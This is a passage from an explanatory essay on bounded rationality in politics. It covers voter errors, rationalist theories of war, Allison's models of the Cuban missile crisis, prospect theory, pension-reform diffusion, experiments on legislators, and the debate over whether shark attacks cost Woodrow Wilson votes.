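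Overconfidence was associated with conservative views in the 2010 survey, but Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), in *Are conservatives overconfident?*, found that conservatives and liberals appear to have been equally overconfident in 1980 and before.

### When the error helps an election

Levy and Razin (2015), in *Correlation neglect, voting behaviour and information aggregation*, show that an electorate of people who count sources twice can choose better than a rational one. In their model, everyone would agree on the right policy if they knew the facts, but some need more convincing than others.

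Suppose that a country should spend more if a recession is coming and save more if not. Voters' leanings run from −1 (towards spending) to 1 (towards saving). Each voter hears two reports that are each right 70 percent of the time. By Levy and Razin's formulas, one report is enough to sway anyone whose leaning is within 0.4 of the centre. Two independent reports that agree can sway anyone within 0.69. Now suppose that a recession is coming, that each voter's two reports repeat a single source, and that the electorate leans towards saving:

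| Voters | Share of electorate | Vote to spend if they spot the repetition | Vote to spend if they count it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly for saving | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaning to saving | 30% | 0% | 21% |
| Moderate | 40% | 28% | 28% |
| Leaning to spending | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Firmly for spending | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **43%** | **61%** |

If a recession is coming, the rational electorate makes the wrong choice. Its voters who lean toward saving know they have heard only one report, which isn't enough to change their minds, so they vote for saving. Those who count the report twice follow it instead. Each of them votes worse by her own standards, but together their votes reflect more of the evidence. If no recession is coming, saving wins in either electorate, with 73 or 71 percent of the vote.

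The benefit depends on different voters hearing different sources. If the same report reached everyone in this example, both electorates would follow it and be wrong 30 percent of the time. The benefit also depends on the kind of error. Levy and Razin show that confirmation bias, in which a voter reads a conflicting second report as agreeing with the first, leaves the vote shares unchanged if opinion is evenly balanced, because the mistakes on the two sides cancel. They contrast their result with a 2009 model by Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein, in which members of a group share their information before deciding, and correlation neglect can make the group choose worse than one person would alone.

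In *Polarized Extremes and the Confused Centre*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2021) find that campaigners can also exploit this error to manipulate voters by coordinating their messages, even if the voters know how reliable each message is on its own. Competition between targeted campaigns polarises voters at the extremes but improves the decisions of moderates. According to Levy and Razin's *Does polarisation of opinions lead to polarisation of platforms?*, more polarised opinions do not always produce more polarised parties.

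### Simple models and the return of populists

People can also ignore a relevant cause altogether. *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism* (Levy, Razin and Young, 2022) models two groups who want the same thing, such as less crime, but disagree about what affects it. The complex group thinks policing and social programmes both matter, while the simple group thinks only policing does. Both groups learn from results by ordinary statistical methods, but the simple group leaves social programmes out of its calculations. The group that cares more about winning the next election takes power.

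Suppose that each unit of policing or of social programmes cuts crime by one point, and that the budget pays for one unit of each or 1.41 units of one alone. The complex group buys one of each, and crime falls by two points. The simple group considers only policing, so it credits the whole fall to that one unit and expects 1.41 units to cut crime by 2.83 points, 0.83 more than its rivals' policy does. The complex group expects crime to fall by only 0.59 points less if the simple group governs. The simple group wins because it cares more about who governs.

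In office, the simple group spends everything on policing, and crime falls by only 1.41 points. As these results accumulate, the group lowers its estimate of policing's effect, until the complex group again has more to lose and returns to power. Good results under the complex group then raise the simple group's estimate again. In the long run, the simple group still overestimates policing's effect by about 41 percent. The two groups alternate in office, and the complex group governs about 59 percent of the time.

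Levy and colleagues interpret the simple group as populists, who see their opponents' other spending as waste or as favours to special interests. This captures only one aspect of populism, and the model assumes that neither group ever reconsiders which causes matter. Alternation in power is also weak evidence for the model, since recessions and scandals bring governments down too, and in the model an economic shock also hurts the group in office more than its rival. A better test would follow people who believe in a single remedy and check whether their confidence in it grows while their opponents govern successfully with a broader policy.

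## How do leaders decide on war, crisis and reform?

A voter loses almost nothing by misjudging what cuts crime, but a president who misjudges an enemy can lose a war. Presidents also have intelligence services and advisers, so one might expect them to come closer to the fully rational benchmark than voters do. War looks like evidence against this, because both sides lose something by fighting and would be better off agreeing to the war's eventual result without it.

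### How rational states can end up fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrates the puzzle of war with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each at least $31. If both were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both.

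Two fully rational states with the same information should agree on the odds of winning a war, so they can disagree only if each knows something the other doesn't. This alone does not explain war, because they could share what they know, but Fearon argues that each has a reason to lie. Suppose two states dispute $100 and each has an even chance of winning a war. One state expects $30 from fighting but does not know whether war would cost its rival $20 or only $5. A rival that would lose $20 accepts $31, while one that would lose $5 insists on at least $45. If the state thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival would lose $20, it does best to demand $69. It then expects 0.8 × $69 + 0.2 × $30 = $61.20, compared with $54 if it demands an amount that either kind of rival would accept. This carries a 20 percent chance of war. A rival that would lose only $5 cannot prevent war by saying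 so, because one that would lose $20 would say the same.

Fearon's other main cause of war is the commitment problem. Suppose that two states divide $100 every year for ten years, that a war now would settle the division for good, and that one state's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 90 percent next year. The declining state expects $480 from fighting now (half of $1,000, minus the $20 cost of war). If it waits, it can get at most $100 this year, and after that it can expect only $70 from fighting (a tenth of $900, minus $20). The rising state would promise it $500 to avoid a war, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was strong. Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argued that these are really commitment problems too.

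Limited information can produce war between states that reason perfectly, so the outbreak of a war does not show that anyone's reasoning was limited. Fearon attributed disagreement to bounded rationality when military analysts on both sides have the same facts but reach different conclusions because the problem is too complicated. Historians can seldom establish that both sides had the same facts, so it is hard to tell whether a war came from limited information or limited reasoning.

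### Governments that act by routine

Fearon treats each state as a single actor. The political scientist Graham Allison had questioned this assumption in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with three models. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Allison's first model treats each government as one person choosing the best means to their ends, and his third treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials. The second, the organisational model, draws on Simon and March and treats a government as a set of large organisations that each handle part of a problem by standard procedures. Leaders choose from the options that these organisations already know how to carry out, and the information they receive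 depends on what those procedures pick up.

Allison used this model to explain why Kennedy learned of the missiles when he did. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Cuba since August. On 9 September, China shot down a U-2 flown by the Chinese Nationalists. The committee that approved U-2 flights feared that another loss would cause an outcry and end the flights. It told pilots to stay near the edge of Cuban airspace and to concentrate on the eastern half of the island, because anti-aircraft missiles were nearing completion in the west. The Soviets were putting the nuclear missiles in the west too.

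On 12 September, a CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a large missile on the road. His report had to pass from agent to agent and reached headquarters on 21 September, two days after the heads of intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union would not send offensive missiles. An analyst noticed that anti-aircraft sites in western Cuba formed the same trapezoid as sites protecting strategic missiles in the Soviet Union, apparently because Soviet crews had built them as they always did.

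On 4 October, the committee approved a flight over the west. The State Department still worried about losing a plane, and the Defense Department argued that the pilot should now be an Air Force officer. The CIA replied that spying was its job. The dispute ended with Air Force pilots learning to fly the CIA's planes, and one of them took the decisive photographs on 14 October. Allison thought a delay of this kind almost inevitable, since many jobs fall between organisations and vigorous organisations try to expand. (CIA records released later put the last few days down to cloud over Cuba, so the quarrel probably cost less time than he believed.)

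Routine also shaped Kennedy's options. At first, he and most of his advisers favoured destroying the missiles in a quick, limited air strike. The Air Force instead planned some 500 sorties against missile sites, airfields and other targets. It had classified the missiles as "mobile" and therefore assumed that a small strike might miss some. Civilian experts checked in the second week, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, and found that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days.

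### Simple rules, complicated behaviour

Allison concluded that the best guide to what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, objected that this does not follow from his premises. Simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, as in chess, which has only six kinds of piece. Suppose that an agency sets a figure between 0 and 1 each year by multiplying 3.7 by last year's figure and by 1 minus that figure. Starting from 0.4, it gets 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and 0.293. A prediction that each year would resemble the last would be far off, although the rule never changes and involves no chance.

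An official who learns from experience can also be less predictable than a fully rational one. Suppose one method works 80 percent of the time and another 50 percent. A fully rational official would eventually stick with the better method. An official who learns from success and failure, like the citizens in the turnout model, will keep switching and use the better method only about 71 percent of the time.

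Bendor and Hammond also rejected the inference that organisations must be limited because individuals are. An organisation can give parts of a problem to different people, who then become experts. It can also have several teams attempt the same job, as the US Navy did for a key component of its Polaris missile. If each of three independent teams has a 40 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 78 percent. Professionals with different training can also supply ideas that would never occur to their colleagues.

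Simon had praised routines because they free people's attention for whatever is new. Allison was gloomier about them, and Bendor and Hammond thought this was because he compared bureaucracies with a perfectly rational individual, beside whom any bureaucracy looks clumsy, while Simon compared them with a limited person working alone. Bendor and Hammond asked how well the United States could have found the missiles in Cuba or run a blockade if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot. Their argument is a logical one, and they did not claim that any agency follows the rules in their examples. Allison may still be right about particular agencies, but he needs evidence about each one.

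Bendor and Hammond also defended the fully rational model, which they thought Allison had made too simple to succeed because he left out strategic interaction. In one of their games, the Soviet Union decides whether to put missiles in Cuba, and the United States decides whether to inspect the island closely. Close inspection is worthwhile only if there are missiles to find, and sending missiles is worthwhile only if the United States is not inspecting closely. In equilibrium both sides must be unpredictable. With the American pay-offs they chose, the Soviets send missiles 60 percent of the time. A surprise like the one in 1962 could therefore happen even if both sides reasoned perfectly.

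### What the archives changed

Allison wrote before most of the records were public. The Kennedy Library released over 17 hours of recordings of Kennedy's advisory committee, 77 percent of the total, only in 1996 and 1997. Holland writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, According to Harvard* that the recordings often contradict the memoir by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. The recordings also cast doubt on the best-known lesson of Allison's bargaining model, that officials' views depend on the office they hold. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of Allison's book, the historian Barton Bernstein pointed out that nothing about being attorney general explains why Robert Kennedy was so hawkish. Bernstein thought personality and experience mattered more.

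Allison also repeated the story that Soviet ships stopped just short of the blockade while the two sides stood "eyeball to eyeball". Beam's *Facts are a Casualty of Missile Crisis* recounts that the journalist Michael Dobbs used naval intelligence logs to show that two of the ships central to the story had turned back the day before and were far from the American warships.

Soviet military documents declassified in 2022 reveal a mistake that Allison could not have known about. According to Radchenko and Zubok's *Blundering on the Brink* (2023), the commander of the Soviet missile forces, an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, visited Cuba and told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles. In July 1962, the missile division's general flew over the sites and saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. He and other officers told their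 superiors at once, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev. Documents in the Wilson Center's online collection, also titled *Blundering on the Brink*, show that the tropical climate corroded equipment and blew fuses. Troops asked for help through the spring and summer, but Moscow did nothing until August.

This supports Allison's general claim that leaders act on what their organisations pass up to them, though fear of contradicting Khrushchev would explain the silence just as well as any routine would. The decision to send missiles fits the organisational model less well, because it was so much Khrushchev's own. Routines were most dangerous where leaders did not know about them. Blanton notes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* that on 27 October, American fighters flew over Alaska to protect a U-2 that had strayed over Siberia. The fighters carried nuclear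 missiles because that was how the Air Force then armed them.

### Leaders who gamble to avoid a loss

Radchenko and Zubok think Khrushchev acted out of resentment of American assertiveness in Europe and fear that Kennedy would invade Cuba. They call his plan a gamble that needed improbably good luck. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, offers a reason why a leader might take such a gamble. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have or expect to have, and that losses hurt more than equal gains please. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to accept it when choosing between losses.

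In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain one. When told that under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die, only 22 percent chose the certain one.

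A territorial dispute shows how much depends on the reference point. Suppose that a country had ten islands until a neighbour seized four. Its leader can accept the loss or fight, with a 48 percent chance of recovering all four and a 52 percent chance of losing four more. Fighting leaves her with 5.84 islands on average, and accepting leaves her with six. Kahneman and Tversky later estimated that people value a gain of *x* at about *x*<sup>0.88</sup> and a loss of *x* at about −2.25*x*<sup>0.88</sup>. Leaving out their further point that people also misweigh probabilities, this gives:

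| Leader's reference point | Value of accepting | Value of fighting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six islands she has now | 0 | −2.3 | accept |
| The ten islands she used to have | −7.6 | −7.3 | fight |

The political scientist Rose McDermott used prospect theory to explain President Jimmy Carter's attempt in April 1980 to rescue the American hostages in Iran. Iranian militants had held them since November, diplomacy had stalled, and Carter was losing support at home. McDermott argued that he saw himself as facing losses and so took a military risk he would otherwise have avoided. Helicopters failed, the commander called off the mission, and eight servicemen died in a collision during the withdrawal.

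The weakness of such explanations is that nobody can observe a reference point directly. Jack Levy, who did much to bring prospect theory into the study of international relations, warned that researchers can easily choose whichever reference point fits the decision. Carter may have compared his position with the time before the hostages were taken, but a president who had got used to the crisis would have compared it with the situation in the spring of 1980. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, faced the same events, opposed the raid and resigned over it. Khrushchev's reference point is also unclear, since he may have been trying to avoid losing Cuba or to gain a better nuclear position. A convincing study has to establish the reference point from letters, speeches or minutes that predate the decision. It also has to show that the gamble was worse on average than the alternative, because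 a fully rational leader would take a gamble that was better on average.

### Psychology for good decisions too

McDermott and Fearon both use rational models to explain sensible decisions and psychology to explain departures from them, as is common in the study of foreign policy. Jonathan Mercer attacked this approach in *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics* (2005). He argued that using psychology to explain only mistakes wrongly implies that rational thought is free of psychology and that accurate judgments need no psychological explanation. Patients with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion can reason well in the abstract but still make disastrous decisions in their own lives, which suggests that good judgment depends on feeling.

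Trust was one of his examples. In a purely calculating account, a government trusts an ally only as far as betrayal would be against the ally's interests, so it is relying on those interests and trust adds nothing. Governments that trust each other more than that can cooperate where purely calculating ones could not, and may do better as a result.

Mercer did not want to discard rational models. His argument creates a practical difficulty for researchers, because a rational benchmark at least gives them a definite prediction to compare decisions with. But it also reveals a bias in how they choose cases. If they look for psychology only in fiascos such as Carter's raid, they will never learn whether the same habits of mind also contribute to successes. Simon held a similar view, since he expected the same limited procedures to produce both successes and failures.

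### Copying the neighbour's pension reform

Leaders usually have more time to decide on domestic reform than they do in a crisis, and they can often see how a policy has worked abroad. In 1981, Chile's military government replaced its public pension system with individual accounts managed by private firms. Peru adopted a version in 1993, and Argentina, Colombia, Uruguay, Mexico, Bolivia and El Salvador followed within about five years. Kurt Weyland examined the spread of these reforms in *Bounded Rationality and Policy Diffusion* (2007), using interviews and documents from Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru.

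Weyland explained the spread of Chilean-style pension reform by three shortcuts that Tversky and Kahneman had identified. Under the availability heuristic, people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. Chile's bold reform was close by, and officials paid little attention to alternatives elsewhere. Under the representativeness heuristic, people draw firm conclusions from small samples. Chilean pension funds had earned more than 10 percent a year after inflation in their first decade, and many officials treated this as a lasting merit of the system. Because of anchoring, officials then stayed close to the Chilean model instead of adapting it thoroughly to their own countries.

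Judging pension returns by one good decade can lead to large errors. A worker who saves $1,000 a year for forty years ends up with about $443,000 if the return is 10 percent, but only $121,000 if it is 5 percent. Chile's pension funds lost money in 1995. The reform is also expensive at first, because the government must keep paying existing pensioners after workers' contributions have moved to private accounts.

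The main rival to Weyland's explanation was rational learning. Fully rational governments with limited information might also have started with a nearby country, since it is easier to study and resembles their own. Weyland replies that officials did not then search systematically for other models and were slow to question Chile's early results. Both explanations predict a wave with a few early adopters, then a rush, then a slowdown, so that pattern does not help decide between them.

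The other rival explanation was pressure from the World Bank, which lent to these countries and favoured private pensions. But its report recommending them came out in 1994, after Peru, Argentina and Colombia had passed their laws. Brazil faced similar pressure but judged the cost of the transition too high and kept its public system. Weyland also compared pensions with health care. International organisations pushed for health reform too, but there was no single striking model to copy, and no comparable wave followed. This comparison is the strongest part of the argument, although pension reform may also have spread more easily because pensions are simpler to redesign. The World Bank's advice and loans probably still helped governments that had already decided to follow Chile.

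### Experiments on politicians

Case studies leave it unclear whether officials think like the people in psychology experiments. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) therefore gave several hundred sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel the kind of problems that psychologists give to students, and compared their answers with those of citizens. Their article, *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, reports four main results:

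- **Framing.** In a version of the disease problem, the politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the options were described as lives saved or lives lost.
- **Sunk costs.** Politicians were more inclined than citizens to keep investing in a failing course of action because they had already spent money on it.
- **The status quo.** They stuck more often to a policy when the researchers presented it as the existing one.
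- **Time.** They also differed from citizens in how they weighed rewards now against rewards later.

Politicians were thus at least as prone to these errors as voters. The choices were hypothetical, though, and some answers may reflect professional experience. A minister who abandons a half-built railway has to explain the waste to voters, which gives her a reason to continue that a citizen lacks. Legislators may have carried this habit of continuing into the experiment, where it counted as an error even though it may be sensible in office.

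Other studies provide little evidence that experience reduces such errors. Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) had 102 people from policy and business, with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or strategy, play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. These experts rejected low offers more often than students and the general public did, and the more experienced experts demanded even more. A reputation for rejecting low offers may help in repeated negotiations, but this behavior contradicts the simplest models of international bargaining.

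Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians figures on how well public and private providers performed. They misread figures that conflicted with their views, and more evidence made their prior opinions matter more. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman analysed some 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty countries, mostly NATO members and their partners. The officials were heavily overconfident. But two minutes of training improved their judgments, which suggests they lacked feedback on their accuracy more than the ability to judge.

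Politicians may be better judges of voters, since elections give them feedback on this subject. Jack Lucas and colleagues (2025) interviewed nearly 1,000 politicians in 11 countries and surveyed more than 12,000 citizens about how people vote. The politicians had a much less flattering view of voters than the citizens did, and thought policy mattered less to how people vote. Their view was closer to that of sceptical political scientists. The study compared opinions, so it does not show which view is right.

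Joshua Kertzer (2022) pooled 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups mostly responded alike. He traced many of the differences in their opinions to the makeup of the elite, which has a larger share of men and graduates, rather than to expertise.

Experiments cannot reproduce the stakes of a war, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments that pay participants more. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 such experiments in 1999 and found that higher pay improved performance where extra effort helps, as in some memory and judgment tasks, but did not by itself eliminate violations of rational choice. Real crises also bring fear and lack of sleep, which laboratory payments do not.

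These experiments test politicians one at a time, but presidents decide with staff and colleagues who can correct them, as Bendor and Hammond stressed. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy's advisers had almost a week before the crisis became public, and most of them gave up their initial preference for an air strike. Kennedy doubted they would have chosen as prudently with less time.

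## Do models of bounded rationality explain more than fully rational ones?

In a 1953 essay on method, Milton Friedman argued that a theory's assumptions need not be true as long as its predictions are good. His examples included the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each had worked out where it would get the most sun, given the position of the others. Leaves do not calculate, but the assumption correctly predicts that they grow more densely on the sunny side. On this view, political scientists may assume that parties and voters maximise if this gives good predictions, even if legislators and diplomats reason badly in experiments.

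Friedman also gave a reason to expect this. Firms whose choices are too far from the most profitable ones lose money and eventually close, so the survivors appear to maximise profit even if their owners act from habit. Parties face a similar pressure, because a party that keeps misjudging voters loses elections and replaces its leaders. In the model by Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, losing parties search blindly, yet policy on a single issue ends up in the same place as in Downs's model, where parties calculate. Voters don't face this pressure, because they can keep voting even if they choose badly.

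It can be hard to judge a model by its predictions alone, because two models may make the same predictions until circumstances change. Suppose turnout in a town is always 50 percent. One model explains this by citizens weighing their sense of duty against the trouble of voting, and another by habit. If the council closes half the polling stations, the first model predicts an immediate fall in turnout and the second a slow one. A researcher could not choose between the models from past turnout, but might be able to by asking people how they decide whether to vote. Evidence about how people choose is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about prediction.

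In his 1985 article, Simon complained that economists chose assumptions because they seemed plausible, never tested them directly, and took a good fit to aggregate data as sufficient support. He thought Friedman's essay had turned this practice into a doctrine.

### How much of the work does rationality do?

Simon accepted that rational models often predict well, but he attributed most of their success to auxiliary assumptions about people's goals, beliefs and perceptions. His main example was Duverger's law, which holds that two parties tend to dominate where the candidate with the most votes wins outright.

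The usual explanation is a rational choice argument. Suppose polls put candidate A at 45 percent, B at 43 and C at 12, and a voter likes C best and A least. Her vote might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking a tie between A and B, and a 1 in 10 million chance of breaking one that involves C. Unless she likes C far more than B, she should vote for B. If most of C's supporters reason this way, C's party declines.

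Simon pointed out that this argument assumes the voter wants to influence who wins this election, believes that one vote may decide it, is fairly sure who the front-runners are, and does not much care about showing public support for C. If she instead wants C's party to look stronger next time, voting for C is just as rational. Simon considered this second voter's belief about the effect of her vote more realistic, since it will certainly raise C's total by one and almost certainly not change who wins. With other goals or beliefs, she might stay home. Rationality alone is compatible with all three choices, so Simon concluded that it does "only a small part of the work" of explaining the law.

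Herbert Simon made the same point about economics. John Maynard Keynes and Robert Lucas had very different theories of recessions, but in both, nearly everyone is rational apart from one lapse, which causes the recession. In Keynes's theory, workers mistake a change in their money wages for a change in what those wages will buy. In Lucas's, businessmen mistake general inflation for a rise in the price of their own product.

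This is a strong argument against claims to predict politics from rationality alone. It is a weaker argument for bounded rationality, because Simon counted the voter's goals, beliefs and expectations among "the limits of rationality". A fully rational voter could also want to encourage a small party or have missed the latest poll. Models of bounded rationality need auxiliary assumptions too, often more than fully rational models do, such as how high aspirations start, how fast they move, and the order in which people look at their options.

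Simon's second example came closer to showing a limit. Douglas Hibbs had found in 1982 that British voters compared the governing party's record on the economy with the opposition's record when it was last in power, and gave recent years more weight. In a simplified version, each year counts for 80 percent as much as the one after it:

| | Growth in last three years in office | Plain average | Weighted average |
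|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2%, 2%, 3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Opposition | 3%, 3%, 1% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

The government comes out ahead, although the two parties' plain averages are the same. Simon interpreted the opposition's record as an aspiration level, which voters use to judge whether the government is satisfactory. He thought a theory of utility maximisation would not have predicted this.

A fully rational voter might also judge the government against the opposition's record. To choose between two parties, she needs some idea of how the opposition would govern, and its last term in office is obvious evidence. She would also give less weight to older years if she thought that parties change. The two explanations make different predictions about how much the size of the gap between the records matters. If the opposition's record works like the threshold in Simon's 1955 model, a government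 that just beats it should satisfy voters as much as one that beats it easily. A Bayesian voter should be much more confident in the government that beats it easily.

Another of Simon's examples concerned goals. In 1984, John Orbell and colleagues studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players could leave the game. They expected cooperators to leave more often than defectors, which would leave groups without their most helpful members. But in the experiments, many cooperators stayed even when leaving would have paid them more, apparently because they cared about the group. The prediction failed because it assumed that players were selfish, and explaining the result doesn't require assuming that their reasoning was limited.

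### Has rational choice taught political scientists anything?

By the early 1990s, about 40 percent of the articles in the *American Political Science Review* used rational choice theory. In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), Donald Green and Ian Shapiro asked what political scientists had learned from it. They found that scholars had never tested a large share of its conjectures, that many of the tested ones had failed, and that the successes mostly restated what everyone already knew.

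Green and Shapiro blamed research habits such as inventing an explanation after seeing the result, as when Riker and Ordeshook added a sense of duty to the calculation of whether to vote. They also blamed the habit of claiming, after a prediction failed, that the theory had never applied to that subject.

Defenders of rational choice replied to Green and Shapiro in a special issue of *Critical Review* and elsewhere. Dennis Chong called his reply *Rational Choice Theory's Mysterious Rivals* because Green and Shapiro had not proposed another theory of similar scope. The lack of a rival is a good reason to keep working with rational choice, but not a reason to believe its predictions.

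Other defenders accepted limits on where the theory applies. Fiorina thought that rational models are most useful where the stakes are high and few people are choosing, as in a legislature, because people have little reason to work hard at a choice that has no effect. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued that the theory explains most where competition or other constraints leave people little room to act otherwise. Their argument resembles Simon's point that the environment matters as much as the mind, and it fits parties better than voters.

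Restricting a theory in this way is legitimate if it is done before the test. Fiorina's version implies that experienced politicians should come closer to the benchmark than citizens. The experiments on Belgian, Canadian and Israeli legislators found no sign of this, though they tested individuals and not whole legislatures.

The complaint about missing tests is out of date. Researchers have since tested the fully rational model in laboratory elections and juries. It correctly predicted the direction of most changes in turnout but was wrong about the effect of the unanimity rule. Neither result was trivial or knowable in advance.

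### A yardstick, and too many alternatives to it

Bryan Jones (1999), in *Bounded Rationality*, went further than Green and Shapiro, writing that research on organisations, surveys and experiments leaves "no doubt about the failure of rational choice as a descriptive model". He still wanted to keep rational choice as a benchmark. Where people repeatedly make similar choices in a stable setting, as in elections or asset markets, he proposed separating the rational part of their behaviour from the part due to mental limits, and measuring the second.

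To attribute the gap between rational predictions and actual behavior to mental limits, a researcher has to know what people want and what they know. In the five-member legislature of the bargaining experiments, a selfish and fully rational proposer keeps 68 percent of the money. Suppose a real proposer keeps 50 percent. The 18-point difference may come from a miscalculation, a taste for fairness, or a correct guess that her colleagues would vote down a less generous offer. Jones's subtraction attributes the whole difference to mental limits unless someone has measured the other two causes.

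Critics of bounded rationality object that a determined researcher can find a rule to fit anything, because once goals and information are given, there is only one way to be fully rational but countless ways to fall short. The turnout models partly justify this worry, since a small change to the learning rule greatly lowers turnout where voting is burdensome.

Rational models can be just as loose, as with the sense of duty in models of turnout. When players expect to repeat a game indefinitely, a very wide range of behaviour can be an equilibrium. Looseness therefore depends on the particular model rather than the school.

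### Did sharks cost Woodrow Wilson votes?

The two approaches seem to make different predictions about how voters respond to events that no government can control. A fully rational voter should judge a government by what it did, while a voter who simply asks whether life has been good lately may punish the government for a drought.

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, two at the seaside and two in a river. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, restate the argument from their 2016 book, *Democracy for Realists*, that the attacks hurt President Wilson's bid for re-election. Holiday resorts had vacancy rates of 75 percent in the high season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. In the four counties that depended on seaside tourism, his share of the vote was about 3 percentage points lower than expected from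 the vote in the rest of the state.

The comparison adjusted for Wilson's 1912 vote share and for counties where party machines controlled many votes. It left out Essex County, whose Democratic boss had fallen out with Wilson before the 1912 election.

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, doubted the finding. (This is Anthony Fowler, not the James Fowler of the turnout and party models.) They first gathered all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. An attack in a county went with a loss of 0.5 points for the president's party, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Then they reran the New Jersey comparison with other choices that seemed defensible to them:

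| Change to the original comparison | Estimated loss for Wilson (points) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | yes |
| Include Essex County | 3.4 | yes |
| Count only the two counties with attacks | 2.8 | no |
| Count all coastal counties | 2.1 | no |
| Drop the control for party machines | 2.3 | no |
| Use another scholar's list of machine counties | 2.1 | no |

Combining such choices in every possible way gave 396 versions. Of these, 91 percent produced a smaller loss than the original, and 74 percent gave results that were not statistically significant.

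Achen and Bartels replied that many of these versions ignore history. The set of all coastal counties includes Hudson, whose waterfront was docks and warehouses, and the other list of machine counties describes the 1960s. They also denied having claimed that sharks sway elections in general. In their account, a shark attack matters only if it causes serious economic losses and people blame the president for them, which is not true of most of the 97 attacks.

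They are right that 396 versions do not all deserve equal weight. But the narrower claim rests on one election in about twenty counties. With so few counties, a well-read historian could probably justify several different ways of making the comparison.

The results for individual towns are even less certain. Achen and Bartels had compared four beach towns in Ocean County with ten nearby towns and reported that Wilson lost 12.8 points more in the beach towns. When Fowler and Hall restored a town they believed the original study had excluded by mistake, the figure fell to 5.6. When they pooled 67 towns from all four counties, the beach towns had moved 0.4 points towards Wilson. Achen and Bartels replied that the revised data misrepresented how people on the Shore voted at the time, and that correcting this restores the effect.

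Fowler and Hall's most damaging test compared coastal with inland counties in 593 state elections with no recent fatal shark attack. The gap was at least as large as New Jersey's in 32 percent of them and statistically significant in 27 percent, when chance alone should make it significant in 5 percent. Achen and Bartels replied that coasts naturally differ from inland areas, since New York City does not vote like the rest of its state. But if coastal counties often swing for unrelated reasons, New Jersey's coastal swing in 1916 is weak evidence that shark attacks changed votes. The test is cruder than the original comparison, so 32 percent may overstate the problem. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returned to the case and to the damage to tourism.

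Fowler and Hall also objected that Achen and Bartels had criticised voters both for reacting to sharks and droughts and for failing to react to locusts and the Spanish flu. If either response counts as a failure, no result could show that voters are competent. Achen and Bartels answer that voters punish a government when politicians or campaigners turn their suffering into a political issue, and that nobody did so for the flu. To test this, a researcher would have to measure, before looking at the votes, how much people blamed the government.

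### Why a rational voter may react to a flood

Even an undisputed shark effect would not prove that voters reason badly. In *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018), Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg show that disasters can change how fully rational people vote by revealing something about the government that would otherwise stay hidden.

Suppose a voter thinks the mayor has a 60 percent chance of being competent and the challenger 50 percent. A competent mayor's flood defences hold 80 percent of the time, and an incompetent one's 40 percent. Without a flood, the voter learns nothing and re-elects the mayor. If there is a flood, the defences hold 64 percent of the time, and she raises her estimate of the mayor's chance of being competent to 75 percent. The other 36 percent of the time they fail, her estimate drops to 33 percent, and she votes for the challenger.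 A flood therefore gives the mayor a 36 percent chance of losing office, even though the voter never blames the mayor for the rain.

For a mayor who starts behind, with a 40 percent chance of being competent, the flood is an opportunity:

| Voter's initial confidence in mayor (challenger 50%) | Chance of re-election without a flood | Chance with a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 64% |
| 40% | 0% | 56% |

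If most incumbents start ahead, disasters will hurt incumbents on average, whether voters punish blindly or learn from the disaster. The two explanations differ for unpopular incumbents. A disaster should hurt them if voters punish blindly but often help them if voters learn from it.

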